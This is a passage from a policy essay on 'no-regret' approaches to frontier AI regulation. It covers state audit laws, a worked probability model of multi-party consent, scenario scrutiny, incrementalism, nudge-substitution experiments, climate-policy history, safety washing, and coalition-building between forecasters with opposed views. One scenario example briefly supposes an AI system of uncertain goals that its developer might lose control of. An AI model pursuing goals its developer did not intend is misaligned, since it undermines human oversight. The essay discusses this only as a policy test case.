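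Legislators also amended the Illinois bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, according to The X Radio, a local station. They clarified who could be an auditor and what the audit should cover, protected companies' confidential information, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Most of these changes could make the audit work better, but the delay means that if powerful AI arrives in late 2026 or 2027, as Clark feared, it will arrive before the first audit.

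The same pattern appears across the country. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares frontier AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most pro-regulatory ones made little progress, while modest bills that mirror what companies already do became law. The strongest provision to pass was the Illinois audit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the California, New York and Illinois laws otherwise very similar. These outcomes show what legislatures will accept, but the rejected bills were not necessarily better, and some may have failed because they were badly designed.

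### Why agreement favours mild measures

Simple arithmetic shows how strongly a requirement of general agreement can favour mild measures. Suppose six parties must each accept a measure: the White House, congressional Republicans, congressional Democrats, the AI companies, safety advocates and the states. Each accepts a mild measure with probability 0.8 and an ambitious one with probability 0.5, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that all six accept is then:

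- mild measure: 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or about 26%
- ambitious measure: 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6%

A modest difference in how each party reacts makes a seventeenfold difference to the chance that a measure is accepted. The ambitious measure would have to do about seventeen times as much good to be equally worth proposing, so a strategist might reasonably prefer the mild one. But the 26% and the 1.6% measure only the chance of acceptance, and people go wrong when they forget this and treat the measures that survive as the ones the problem requires.

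The result also depends on how many parties have a veto. With three parties instead of six, the chances are about 51% and 12.5%, and the ambitious measure needs to be only about four times as good. Illinois did not need the consent of Congress or the White House, which may be one reason it could go further than either.

Parties also react to the same events, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose that times are equally likely to be calm or alarming, and that each party accepts the ambitious measure with probability 0.1 in calm times and 0.9 in alarming times. Each party still accepts it half the time overall. But the chance that all six accept is now half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%, which is slightly higher than the mild measure's chance in the first calculation.

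This version fits 2026 better. Someone who dropped the ambitious measure because it had a 1.6% chance would have had nothing ready when an alarming event raised that chance to 53%. Anyone who expects such events should therefore draft and test measures that nobody will accept yet.

A link between the parties' reactions can also make agreement less likely. If one party opposes whatever its rival supports, a measure that needs them both has no chance, even if each accepts half of all proposals. The calculation also treats measures as fixed. In practice the parties bargain, as they did in Illinois, and a party may accept a measure it dislikes in exchange for one it wants.

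### Measures that are too small, and measures nobody examines

A strategy that consists of widely accepted measures can fail because the measures are too small for the worst scenario, or because the people who chose them never examined anything bolder.

Clark's four actions have the first fault by his own account, but he avoided the second by naming bolder measures and working out what they would cost. The Institute for Progress similarly asked the government testing centre to write guidelines for very rapid progress without committing anyone to use them. The Centre for Future Generations kept options on its list that its evaluators had marked as potentially controversial. The worry about unexamined measures therefore applies to some no-regret lists much more than to others.

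Sometimes only small measures are achievable, but there is rarely a good reason not to study large ones. Studying a measure takes a few people's time and needs nobody's consent. Governments may still do something drastic even if nobody has studied it. In June 2026, with no federal testing law in place, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. Officials who had already worked out when to stop a model, and on what evidence, would have been better prepared to make that decision.

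The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, has proposed a way of finding both faults. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their own incentives. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. For example, a call for "democratic" AI development may turn out to contain no plan, and a plan to beat China may leave out what the United States would do after winning.

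Its example of a measure that misses the main problem is legal liability. In the story, a leading American company is using an AI system to make its research fifty times faster and does not know whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can either continue, and maybe lose control of the system, or stop and lose its lead. A law that makes developers pay for harm might have prevented some careless product releases earlier, but it plays no role at this point in the story.

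Mandatory testing before release would do little better here, because the company is using the system internally and has not released it. So a measure can be bold enough to provoke a backlash and still be too small for the worst case. Anthropic's framework addresses part of this gap by requiring companies' risk reports to cover any internal model substantially riskier than those they sell. Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months.

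The test can also change the order in which people do things. While writing its scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, but noticed that neither could check the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story. Verification is also on the Institute for Progress's low-regret list. Studying a pause, one of the most contested ideas in AI policy, had shown that this less controversial measure was urgent. People who consider only uncontroversial measures may therefore prioritise the wrong ones.

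The group does not require every measure to solve the whole problem. Someone who proposes a marginal improvement can look for a scenario in which it matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their usual forecast to reach it. The group also concedes that a good story does not prove that a policy is good. Writers can become attached to one scenario, or feel more certain of it because they added detail, so a policy should also work in many other plausible scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for a similar purpose.

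*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh for the same group, gives examples of policies that pass the test. Marsh is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies. He wants a joint committee of Congress to investigate rapid AI progress, with the power to summon company leaders. He also wants a registry of where the world's AI chips are, and a plan for converting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. The committee is a modest request, but converting the data centres would take an agency with a few thousand installers and auditors.

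Marsh has low confidence in several measures that other writers put on their no-regret lists. Highly secure data centres would make models harder to steal, but they might hide how fast a company was progressing, making a secret acceleration more likely. He is unsure whether export controls on chips help or hurt, because they might make a deal with China harder to reach. Increasing AI expertise in government, which nearly every list recommends, could also help officials concentrate power, although he thinks the benefits outweigh this risk.

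His ranking depends on his beliefs that a race between companies is the most likely course and would probably end in disaster, and that an agreement between the United States and China offers by far the best chance of avoiding it. A reader who shares neither belief would write different stories and keep different policies. Scenario scrutiny makes such assumptions visible but can't show whether they are correct.

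### The case for small steps

Political scientists had a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank all their values, list every option and predict every consequence, as textbooks recommend. They can, however, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. He thought this method was usually better as well as more realistic. Experience with earlier steps helps officials predict the results of the next. They do not need forecasts that nobody can make, and if a step turns out badly, they can often correct it quickly.

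Lindblom also defended agreement as a test of policy. People who disagree about values can still agree on a measure, and he thought their agreement was often the only practical evidence that the measure was good. For instance, American liberals had supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives had supported it to weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. On this view, the six-party requirement removes ambitious proposals, but it also has each party check the measure for harms that the others would overlook.

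Yehezkel Dror replied in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that the method works only under certain conditions. Present policy must produce broadly satisfactory results, so that small improvements are enough. The problems and the means of dealing with them must also stay much the same over time, because otherwise experience with earlier steps is a poor guide. Dror feared that officials would use Lindblom's argument to justify inertia where these conditions did not hold.

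Whether AI meets Dror's conditions depends on the forecast. People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, can accept all three. In their view, companies and regulators will have decades to adjust, and familiar tools such as product safety rules and incident reports will mostly be enough. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years will reject the conditions. Amodei observes that AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, and that Congress can take nearly that long to act on anything. The means of responding are also new, since nobody has yet built the technology to verify a pause or a full set of institutions to test models.

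If small steps are reliable only when change is gradual, a strategy made entirely of small steps favours people who expect gradual change. This is a difficulty for the no-regret framing, which is attractive because nobody has to choose a forecast.

The speed of learning matters too. Lindblom's official takes a step, sees what happens and adjusts. SB 315 requires the Illinois agency to publish reports recommending updates to the law, but the first is not due until 2029, about two and a half years after the governor signed the bill. Lindblom later argued, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy faster than an occasional large one. The states have made small changes quickly, with Illinois adding audits to the California model within a year. But Illinois legislators had little evidence by then of how California's law was working,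 so they acted without much of the learning that Lindblom thought made small steps safe.

His argument also assumes that officials can reverse their mistakes. People who lost control of a powerful AI system might not get a second attempt, which is a reason to do more at the start. Clark's point about power is a reason to do less, because a government that never returns its powers cannot easily undo an excessive first step. A time limit on new powers would answer part of Clark's concern, but it would not help if officials abused the powers before they expired.

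### Could drastic measures do more harm?

Winter and Bullock accept low-cost measures but want governments to pursue them aggressively, which offers one reply to the charge of timidity. For example, the US government's testing centre is still far short of the budget that the Institute for Progress recommends, and the government could close that gap without adopting a more controversial policy. A strategy can therefore be ambitious without provoking more opposition. This reply is weaker where the government lacks authority, since even a fully funded centre could not make a company submit a model for testing or delay its release.

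The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more fundamental reply that supporters of bold measures are wrong to treat them as insurance. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligent AI would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. By this they mean a technology as important as electricity, whose effects arrive over decades and which people can keep under control.

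They mainly criticise nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open models. They think such limits will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given capability keeps falling. Governments would have to enforce the limits ever more harshly. The few permitted companies would face less competition, and only their own researchers would have the access needed for much safety work. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw could expose them all. Governments that counted on keeping AI scarce might also neglect the defences they would need once somebody leaked or stole a model.

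Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of AI risk are such beliefs because no record of similar events or reliable model supports them. In their experience, many scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority. On this account, the blowback Clark describes was partly a principled objection. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

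This is a strong argument against licences and bans on open models. It is weaker against mandatory testing, which does not by itself limit who may build AI and would produce the kind of evidence the two want governments to collect. They themselves recommend transparency requirements for developers. A power to block releases is closer to what they oppose, although Anthropic's version would apply only to companies with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Some of their reasoning depends on facts that may have changed. They expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, and said that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless the balance shifted. Amodei thinks Mythos showed that the most capable models now pose very real risks to cybersecurity.

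Narayanan and Kapoor have their own list of no-regret policies, which they hope people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on. It includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. But they also recommend promoting competition and open model releases. They expect this to make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but concede that the same policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. In Clark's terms these are regretful actions, though they rest on the opposite forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Someone who expects short timelines could ask for mandatory testing on the same terms.

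## Can the no-regret label serve as political cover?

Strategists who recommend only measures that nobody disputes may be too cautious, but they do want to reduce the risks of AI. The political-cover objection concerns people who would rather not act, or who want something else, and find the label useful. They could use it in three ways:

- *Substitution*: a government adopts a cheap measure and claims to have dealt with the problem, which weakens demand for a stronger one.
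- *Relabelling*: a group presents a contested programme that it already wanted as common sense.
- *Delay*: opponents of a rule insist that nothing should happen until everyone agrees or the evidence is complete.

Most of the evidence comes from other fields. The experiments on substitution used climate and pension policies, and the history of relabelling is mostly about US climate policy. Writers on AI have complained about delay and token gestures, but they use the phrases "evidence-based policy" and "safety washing", not "no-regret".

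### Does a cheap measure replace a stronger one?

A nudge is a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Some critics worried that governments would use nudges in place of taxes and regulation. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that the economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, complained in 2017 that a commentary on the subject had cited only a newspaper opinion piece. Loewenstein had co-written that piece. The three behavioural scientists then ran six experiments, which they published in 2019.

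The nudge required electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other half could adopt the same tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, alone or with the nudge.

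In some later experiments, the tax was described as more costly to households. In others, participants answered questions about the two policies one after the other, in different orders. Still others used pension policies instead, with automatic enrolment in a workplace pension as the nudge and higher social security contributions as the tax.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support with the nudge available, or asked about first | Significant at 5%? |
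|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: climate | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 1B: climate, mild description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| 1B: climate, costly description | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| 2: climate tax, green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 2: climate tax, pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| 3A: climate | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 3A: pensions | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 3B: climate, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
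| 3B: pensions, policy-school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| 4: climate | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tax fell in every comparison except the one that paired it with an unrelated nudge. This exception suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so question order alone can't explain the result. More than half of the alumni had held a job that influenced public policy, yet they reacted much like everyone else.

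Participants in the first experiment rated the two policies as about equally effective, although a carbon tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, one group was therefore told, before deciding on the tax, that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. In this group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who had considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed (79% and 82%). Telling another group that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the carbon tax equally. The substitution effect therefore seems to disappear when people learn how little the nudge achieves, though the effect was only borderline significant in this experiment.

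If the effect carries over to real politics, a measure that costs almost nothing could do more harm than good, and so fail even the status-quo reading of "no-regret". If offering the nudge reduces the tax's chance of becoming law by 15 percentage points, the expected gain from offering it is *N* − 0.15*T*, where *N* is the benefit of the nudge and *T* the benefit of the tax. This is negative if the tax would do more than about seven times as much good as the nudge.

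But these experiments do not show that a 15-point fall in survey support lowers the chance of a law by 15 points. The decisions were hypothetical, and legislatures respond to lobbyists and party leaders as well as to public opinion. The experiments also measured public support, while the objection is mainly about what leaders do.

Other research gives conflicting results. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes earlier surveys connected with *setsuden*, the Japanese practice of saving electricity. People who had done one easy thing, such as recycling an item in the past week, were less inclined to support a carbon tax, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax.

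By contrast, *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. One condition for a reduction was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three surveys of between 1,037 and 2,461 American adults. Reminding people of what they had already done made them more likely to feel they had done enough, but no less willing to take part in collective action. The reminders had no effect on support for a carbon tax paid by individuals and increased support for one paid by companies.

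These studies do not directly contradict the experiments with nudges, because remembering that you recycled is different from being offered a second government policy. But they suggest that substitution depends on the situation, particularly on who pays for the stronger measure. Many proposed AI rules would fall on a few large companies, so on this evidence substitution should be less likely.

A related explanation is that measures compete for attention. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, argues that policies aimed at individual behaviour can distract the public from systemic changes, even if the two would work well together. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, think behavioural scientists should consider this side effect before they publish advice on individual behaviour. In *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, taken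 from their later book, they discuss the corporations that promoted personal choices as the answer to systemic problems. If people's attention is limited, telling them that the cheap measure is weak may not be enough, because someone also has to draw their attention to the stronger one.

None of this research involved AI. The closest equivalent would be a government that gives its testing centre more money and then tells voters it has made AI safe. If voters believed this, they might lose interest in a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing. But early measures can also build support for later ones, so the net effect is not necessarily negative.

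### "No regrets" in US climate politics

American officials argued this way before the IPCC put its definition in a glossary. In January 1989, James Baker, President George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, told an IPCC meeting that governments should begin with steps they could already justify on grounds other than climate change. His examples were cutting CFCs, using energy more efficiently and planting forests. "No regrets" became the usual name for the administration's approach.

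Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs because these gases destroy the ozone layer, so the United States would have cut them without any climate policy. The administration opposed binding limits on carbon dioxide, and the UN climate treaty that Bush signed in 1992 contained none. This record fits the political-cover objection, since the administration could point to a list of measures while resisting the one that most directly addressed the problem. It also fits a sincere belief that the science, which the IPCC first assessed only in 1990, did not yet justify the expense.

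Ten years later, free-market writers used the phrase to argue for deregulation. Jonathan Adler and colleagues at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, published "Greenhouse Policy without Regrets" in July 2000. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, reprints the summary, which proposes four kinds of measures:

- removing regulations that obstruct new technology;
- ending energy subsidies;
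- deregulating electricity markets;
- deregulating transport, for example by letting airlines choose more efficient routes.

Adler and his colleagues wrote that these reforms would bring economic and environmental benefits whether or not climate change was a serious threat. Some of the measures may well be no-regret in this co-benefit sense. Ending fossil fuel subsidies, for instance, could both save money and reduce emissions.

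But they also conceded that the measures "may not significantly reduce total greenhouse-gas emissions", though they expected emissions per unit of output to fall. They estimated that more flexible routes could reduce the energy used per flight by up to 17%. If cheaper flying then increased the number of flights by more than about 20%, airlines would use more energy than before. In that case the reform could still benefit passengers and the economy, but it would be a poor response to climate change.

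The summary's strongest claim is that deregulation is the only approach to climate change that governments can pursue without regret. This conclusion is based on a comparison with costly controls such as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. A modest home insulation programme might also have passed the co-benefit test, but it would have required the government to do more rather than less.

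A later post on MasterResource uses the label against the Green New Deal, an American proposal for large public investment in clean energy. It counts power stations' switch from coal to natural gas as an example of no-regrets policy. It also warns about companies that seek mandatory emission limits to gain an advantage over rivals. The same suspicion could apply to its own example, because gas producers profit from that switch.

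Under the co-benefit reading, supporters who wanted a measure before they became concerned about the risk are not necessarily relabelling it. This reading selects measures that are worth doing anyway, and somebody has usually wanted such measures for years. The European Commission, for example, launched a plan for a common capital market in 2015, and the Centre for Future Generations did nothing dishonest by including a similar reform in its options for preparing Europe for AI. It is misleading, however, to use the benefits of an old programme to suggest that it deals with a new risk.

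### Relabelling in AI policy

The Competitive Enterprise Institute has since applied its climate policy approach to AI. Broughel's *Rules for Robots* adapts a framework that the institute's founder, Fred Smith, developed in 1997 during the Kyoto debate. Broughel distinguishes "prevention", which relies on regulation, from "resilience", which relies on markets and the wealth they create. He then considers eight scenarios, which differ in whether artificial general intelligence is possible, how dangerous it would be, and whether policy could reduce the danger at a reasonable cost.

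He finds that resilience is the better strategy in four scenarios: AGI is impossible, AGI is harmless, or it poses a moderate or existential risk that no policy can address. In the other four, his answer is "prevention or resilience". Since prevention is never clearly better, he concludes that resilience should be the default.

In the four undecided scenarios, either strategy might be better depending on the details, so this is not a no-regret argument, although it resembles one. These are also the scenarios in which AI is dangerous and policy can help. Suppose resilience is better by 1 unit in each of its four scenarios, while prevention is better by 10 units in one of the others and the two are equal in the remaining three. Resilience is then better in four scenarios and prevention in only one, but prevention has a higher expected value if all eight are equally likely. Its largest regret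 is also smaller, at 1 unit compared with 10 for resilience.

Counting scenarios also lets the author influence the result. For example, dividing the harmless scenario into three kinds of harmless AI would add two more scenarios that favor resilience. Broughel does not treat the default as absolute. He accepts that strict controls make sense when a disaster is fairly likely and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

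Lists that recommend government action raise the same question about interests. Jack Clark's four "no regret" actions included investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation. His company, Anthropic, needs large quantities of chips and electricity. The Institute for Progress's low-regret list includes faster approval for data centres and tighter export controls on chips. American AI companies would gain from cheaper computing and weaker Chinese competitors. Chipmakers would sell more to American data centres but lose customers in China.

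People who gain commercially from a measure have an incentive to call it uncontroversial, but their gain does not show that the measure is bad or that its supporters chose it for that reason. Export controls and data centres are contested on their merits, so a reader who saw them described only as "low-regret" would overestimate how much people agree about them.

The Institute for Progress publishes the criteria for its no-regret label, so readers can use them to challenge the list. One criterion is that each measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Cheaper electricity helps all data centres, including those that run ordinary business software, so it does not meet a literal reading of this criterion.

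The safety case for the measure depends on the assumption that companies will use a longer American lead to be careful. Published criteria do not prevent relabelling, since the same people choose the criteria and the measures. But the criteria do make it easier for an outsider to find assumptions like this one.

### Calls to wait for evidence

Someone who opposes an AI rule can ask for more evidence instead of arguing that the rule is bad. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this practice. The paper objects to the demand that AI regulation meet a high standard of evidence, which is different from the no-regret label. The two can have the same effect if a government adopts only measures that nobody disputes and postpones the rest until the dispute is over.

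Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told California's governor that current evidence did not justify the precautions in SB 1047. Casper and colleagues print the three statements without names and invite readers to guess who made which.

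The striking resemblance does not show that the sceptics about AI are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, while no comparable evidence existed in 2024 for catastrophic harm from AI. The precedents show that a demand for evidence can serve an industry that wants delay, but people can also make that demand in good faith. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, has also supported more money for the government's AI testing centre, which would help produce the evidence she asked for.

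Casper and colleagues find a clearer warning sign in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers. Five of them, including Meta's vice-president for AI research and the co-founders of several start-ups, had ties to AI or data companies that the article did not list. In October 2024 the researchers added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name those affiliations.

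The article also sets four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of possible policy responses. Casper and colleagues find them easy to agree with but too vague to use, and argue that existing reports may already meet them. They worry that others could use similar proposals as token gestures to obstruct regulation. If nobody has defined what counts as reaching a milestone, an opponent of regulation can always claim that more research is needed.

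Governments that wait also assume that the evidence will arrive before the harm does. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still survive nine flights about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A few years without an AI catastrophe would give a government little evidence about a risk of that size, and even less about models that nobody has built yet.

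They also argue that companies will not produce enough evidence voluntarily. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A government that waits for this evidence could therefore wait a long time.

They propose separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to adopt rules requiring companies to register their models, assess risks and report incidents, since these would produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for rules of this second kind. In February 2025 the United States and Britain had each fully achieved only one, a government institute for AI, while the EU had achieved nine.

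Casper and colleagues defend these rules with an essentially low-regret argument. If a registration requirement covers the wrong companies, those companies do some unnecessary paperwork, which is a tiny burden compared with the possible harms from AI. People who want governments to act can therefore use the same reasoning as people who want them to wait.

The proposed rules could also become political cover if officials collected reports that nobody read and claimed that AI was under control. As some protection against this, companies would publish redacted versions of their documents, and courts could compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors. A company that did much less than its rivals to prevent harm would have a harder time defending itself.

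### "Safety washing"

In 2025 some AI safety advocates used the term "safety washing" for gestures that show concern about safety but require little and do not address the most serious risks. Their main example was the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. Safety had been the subject of the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but in Paris it was part of one of five themes. The final declaration had a single paragraph on safety, with promises of more work on information integrity and transparency but no mention of catastrophic risks.

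The advocates also objected to the wording, which presents "trust and safety" as something countries need to benefit economically from AI. They concluded that many governments and companies now feel obliged to mention safety but not to do much about it. They believed small gains negotiated with such partners would be inadequate if powerful AI arrived soon.

The declaration shows that governments can mention safety without committing to much, but it is weak evidence that doing so prevented a stronger commitment. The United States and Britain did not sign even this text. Britain complained that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. A stronger declaration might have satisfied Britain, but the American vice-president had come to Paris to talk about AI's opportunities and openly dismissed worries about safety.

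The charge can also apply to the people who make it. Others in the AI safety movement replied that many of its members work for AI companies, or have money in them, and defend those companies' efforts to build powerful AI more carefully than their competitors do. This raises the same question the advocates were asking about governments, which is whether the work reduces the risk or only makes the companies look responsible.

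### What would show that the label is cover?

A policy can deserve the no-regret label even if politicians misuse the term. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that nudges can reduce support for a tax, but they think governments should use both and explain that one does not replace the other. Similarly, if a testing laboratory is worth its cost, a minister's boasts about it are relevant to the decision to fund it only if they make a stronger measure less likely.

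Outsiders can rarely establish motives, so motives are a poor guide to whether this has happened. The Paris summit was unusual because its lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, openly wanted to move the discussion away from catastrophic risks. Adler is a more typical case. MasterResource complains that he later supported a carbon tax, which would be surprising if his earlier argument had been only a pretext for avoiding one. The undisclosed company ties that Casper and colleagues found are a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong or insincere.

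Critics therefore need to show that the label has effects, which requires some idea of what would have happened without it. That is hard to know even for events long past. Under the Kyoto target, US emissions between 2008 and 2012 were supposed to average 7% below the 1990 level, but the US government's inventory put 2012 emissions about 5% above it. Broughel nonetheless writes that the United States roughly met its target without joining the treaty, which would suggest that staying out did little harm. Even accurate figures would not show how much the country would have emitted as a member.

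Researchers could repeat the nudge experiments with AI policies. They could ask one group whether companies should have to pass an outside test before releasing a powerful model, and ask a second group the same question after offering it the option of a larger government testing centre. Lower support for the requirement in the second group would be direct evidence of substitution. If support recovered once people learned that the centre cannot make a company submit its models, better information would be at least part of the remedy.

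Until someone does this, the best available protection is a more precise claim, which is harder to abuse because it names the comparator, the scenarios and the people who bear the burden. Adler and his colleagues were precise and still used "no regrets" to promote deregulation. But they admitted that total emissions might not fall much, so any reader could see that their programme was not a substitute for limits on emissions.

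The nudge experiments suggest that a no-regret claim should also state how much of the problem the measure would leave unsolved, which most omit. A fuller claim about the American testing centre might be that raising its budget from $15 million to $84 million, at taxpayers' expense, would be better than leaving it unchanged whether timelines are short or long, but would not give the government power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A politician who had made that claim would find it difficult to present the larger budget as a solution.

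## Does the framing build coalitions that can do more later?

Most of the objections treat "no-regret" as a claim about how good a measure is. Its defenders can answer that they use it as a rule for finding measures that people who disagree can support for their own reasons. People who expect very powerful AI by 2030 and people who don't expect it in their lifetimes will not settle their dispute before the next budget. If each side promotes only its favourite measure, they may block each other and get nothing. Under this rule, a shared measure doesn't have to be the best use of the money, only better than what the two sides would achieve without it, so the opportunity-cost objection does not refute the rule.

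In the worked example of a government with one team of specialists, officials with opposed forecasts might do better by splitting the team between their favourite projects than by agreeing on a moderate one. But that bargain depends on trust, since a later government could keep one project and cancel the other. A measure that both sides want carries less of this risk, and working on it may build trust between them.

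Defenders of the framing claim that people with opposed forecasts can agree on useful measures now, and that these measures make larger ones easier to adopt later. There is good evidence for the first claim. The evidence for the second is much weaker and comes mostly from climate policy.

### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges might agree that a city cannot ban a march, although one values free speech because it helps people find the truth and the other because it respects their autonomy. Sunstein thinks such agreements help keep a society stable and let people with different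 beliefs show each other respect.

People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what follows from it. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "equality under the law", from agreements on particular doctrines and practices. He thinks abstract agreements are crucial to making a constitution, and particular ones to living under it. In AI policy, "AI should be safe" is an abstract phrase, whereas an $84 million budget for a testing centre is a particular practice.

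Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted to unite researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, with those who worry about far more advanced systems. They recommended setting a theoretical disagreement aside if the practical problem is urgent and the disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to work through it.

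Stix and Maas argue that policymakers may see a divided field as a collection of interest groups and discount its advice, while a united one has more influence. They compare three earlier technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced a complicated subject to a caricature and, in Stix and Maas's view, led the field to miss a chance to promote responsible development. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. From the 1950s, a group of technical and social scientists opposed missile defence systems and helped prepare the way for the treaty that limited them in 1972.

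The missile defence case is better evidence for united action than for seeking uncontroversial measures. The scientists agreed on a concrete but demanding goal, and they had to persuade US officials to accept it. A coalition with broad membership can therefore still ask for something contested.

Stix and Maas suggest that the two groups of AI researchers could cooperate on publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, the integrity of public debate, and protection against systems that manipulate people. On publication, for instance, one researcher may worry about misinformation from today's language models and another about open access to much more powerful ones. Both could support norms that make researchers consider misuse before they publish. Stix and Maas also hope that joint policies would last longer, because they would not depend on further advances in AI or become obsolete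 if those advances came.

Proponents of an agreement that skips the underlying dispute concede that it may be brittle, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying. They also accept that it is a stopgap and that deeper debate remains necessary in the long run. If the two groups settle on policy X too early, they may end a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Seeking such an agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

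Stix and Maas worry most about vagueness. A careless agreement might commit everyone to "responsible AI development" without specifying what anyone has to do. The groups would then have given up an honest debate about principles and received no policy in return. They therefore recommend staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

### What two opposed groups of forecasters agreed on

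The best test of the idea so far is Asterisk's November 2025 article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its authors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AI is a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a two-day workshop at CSET that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

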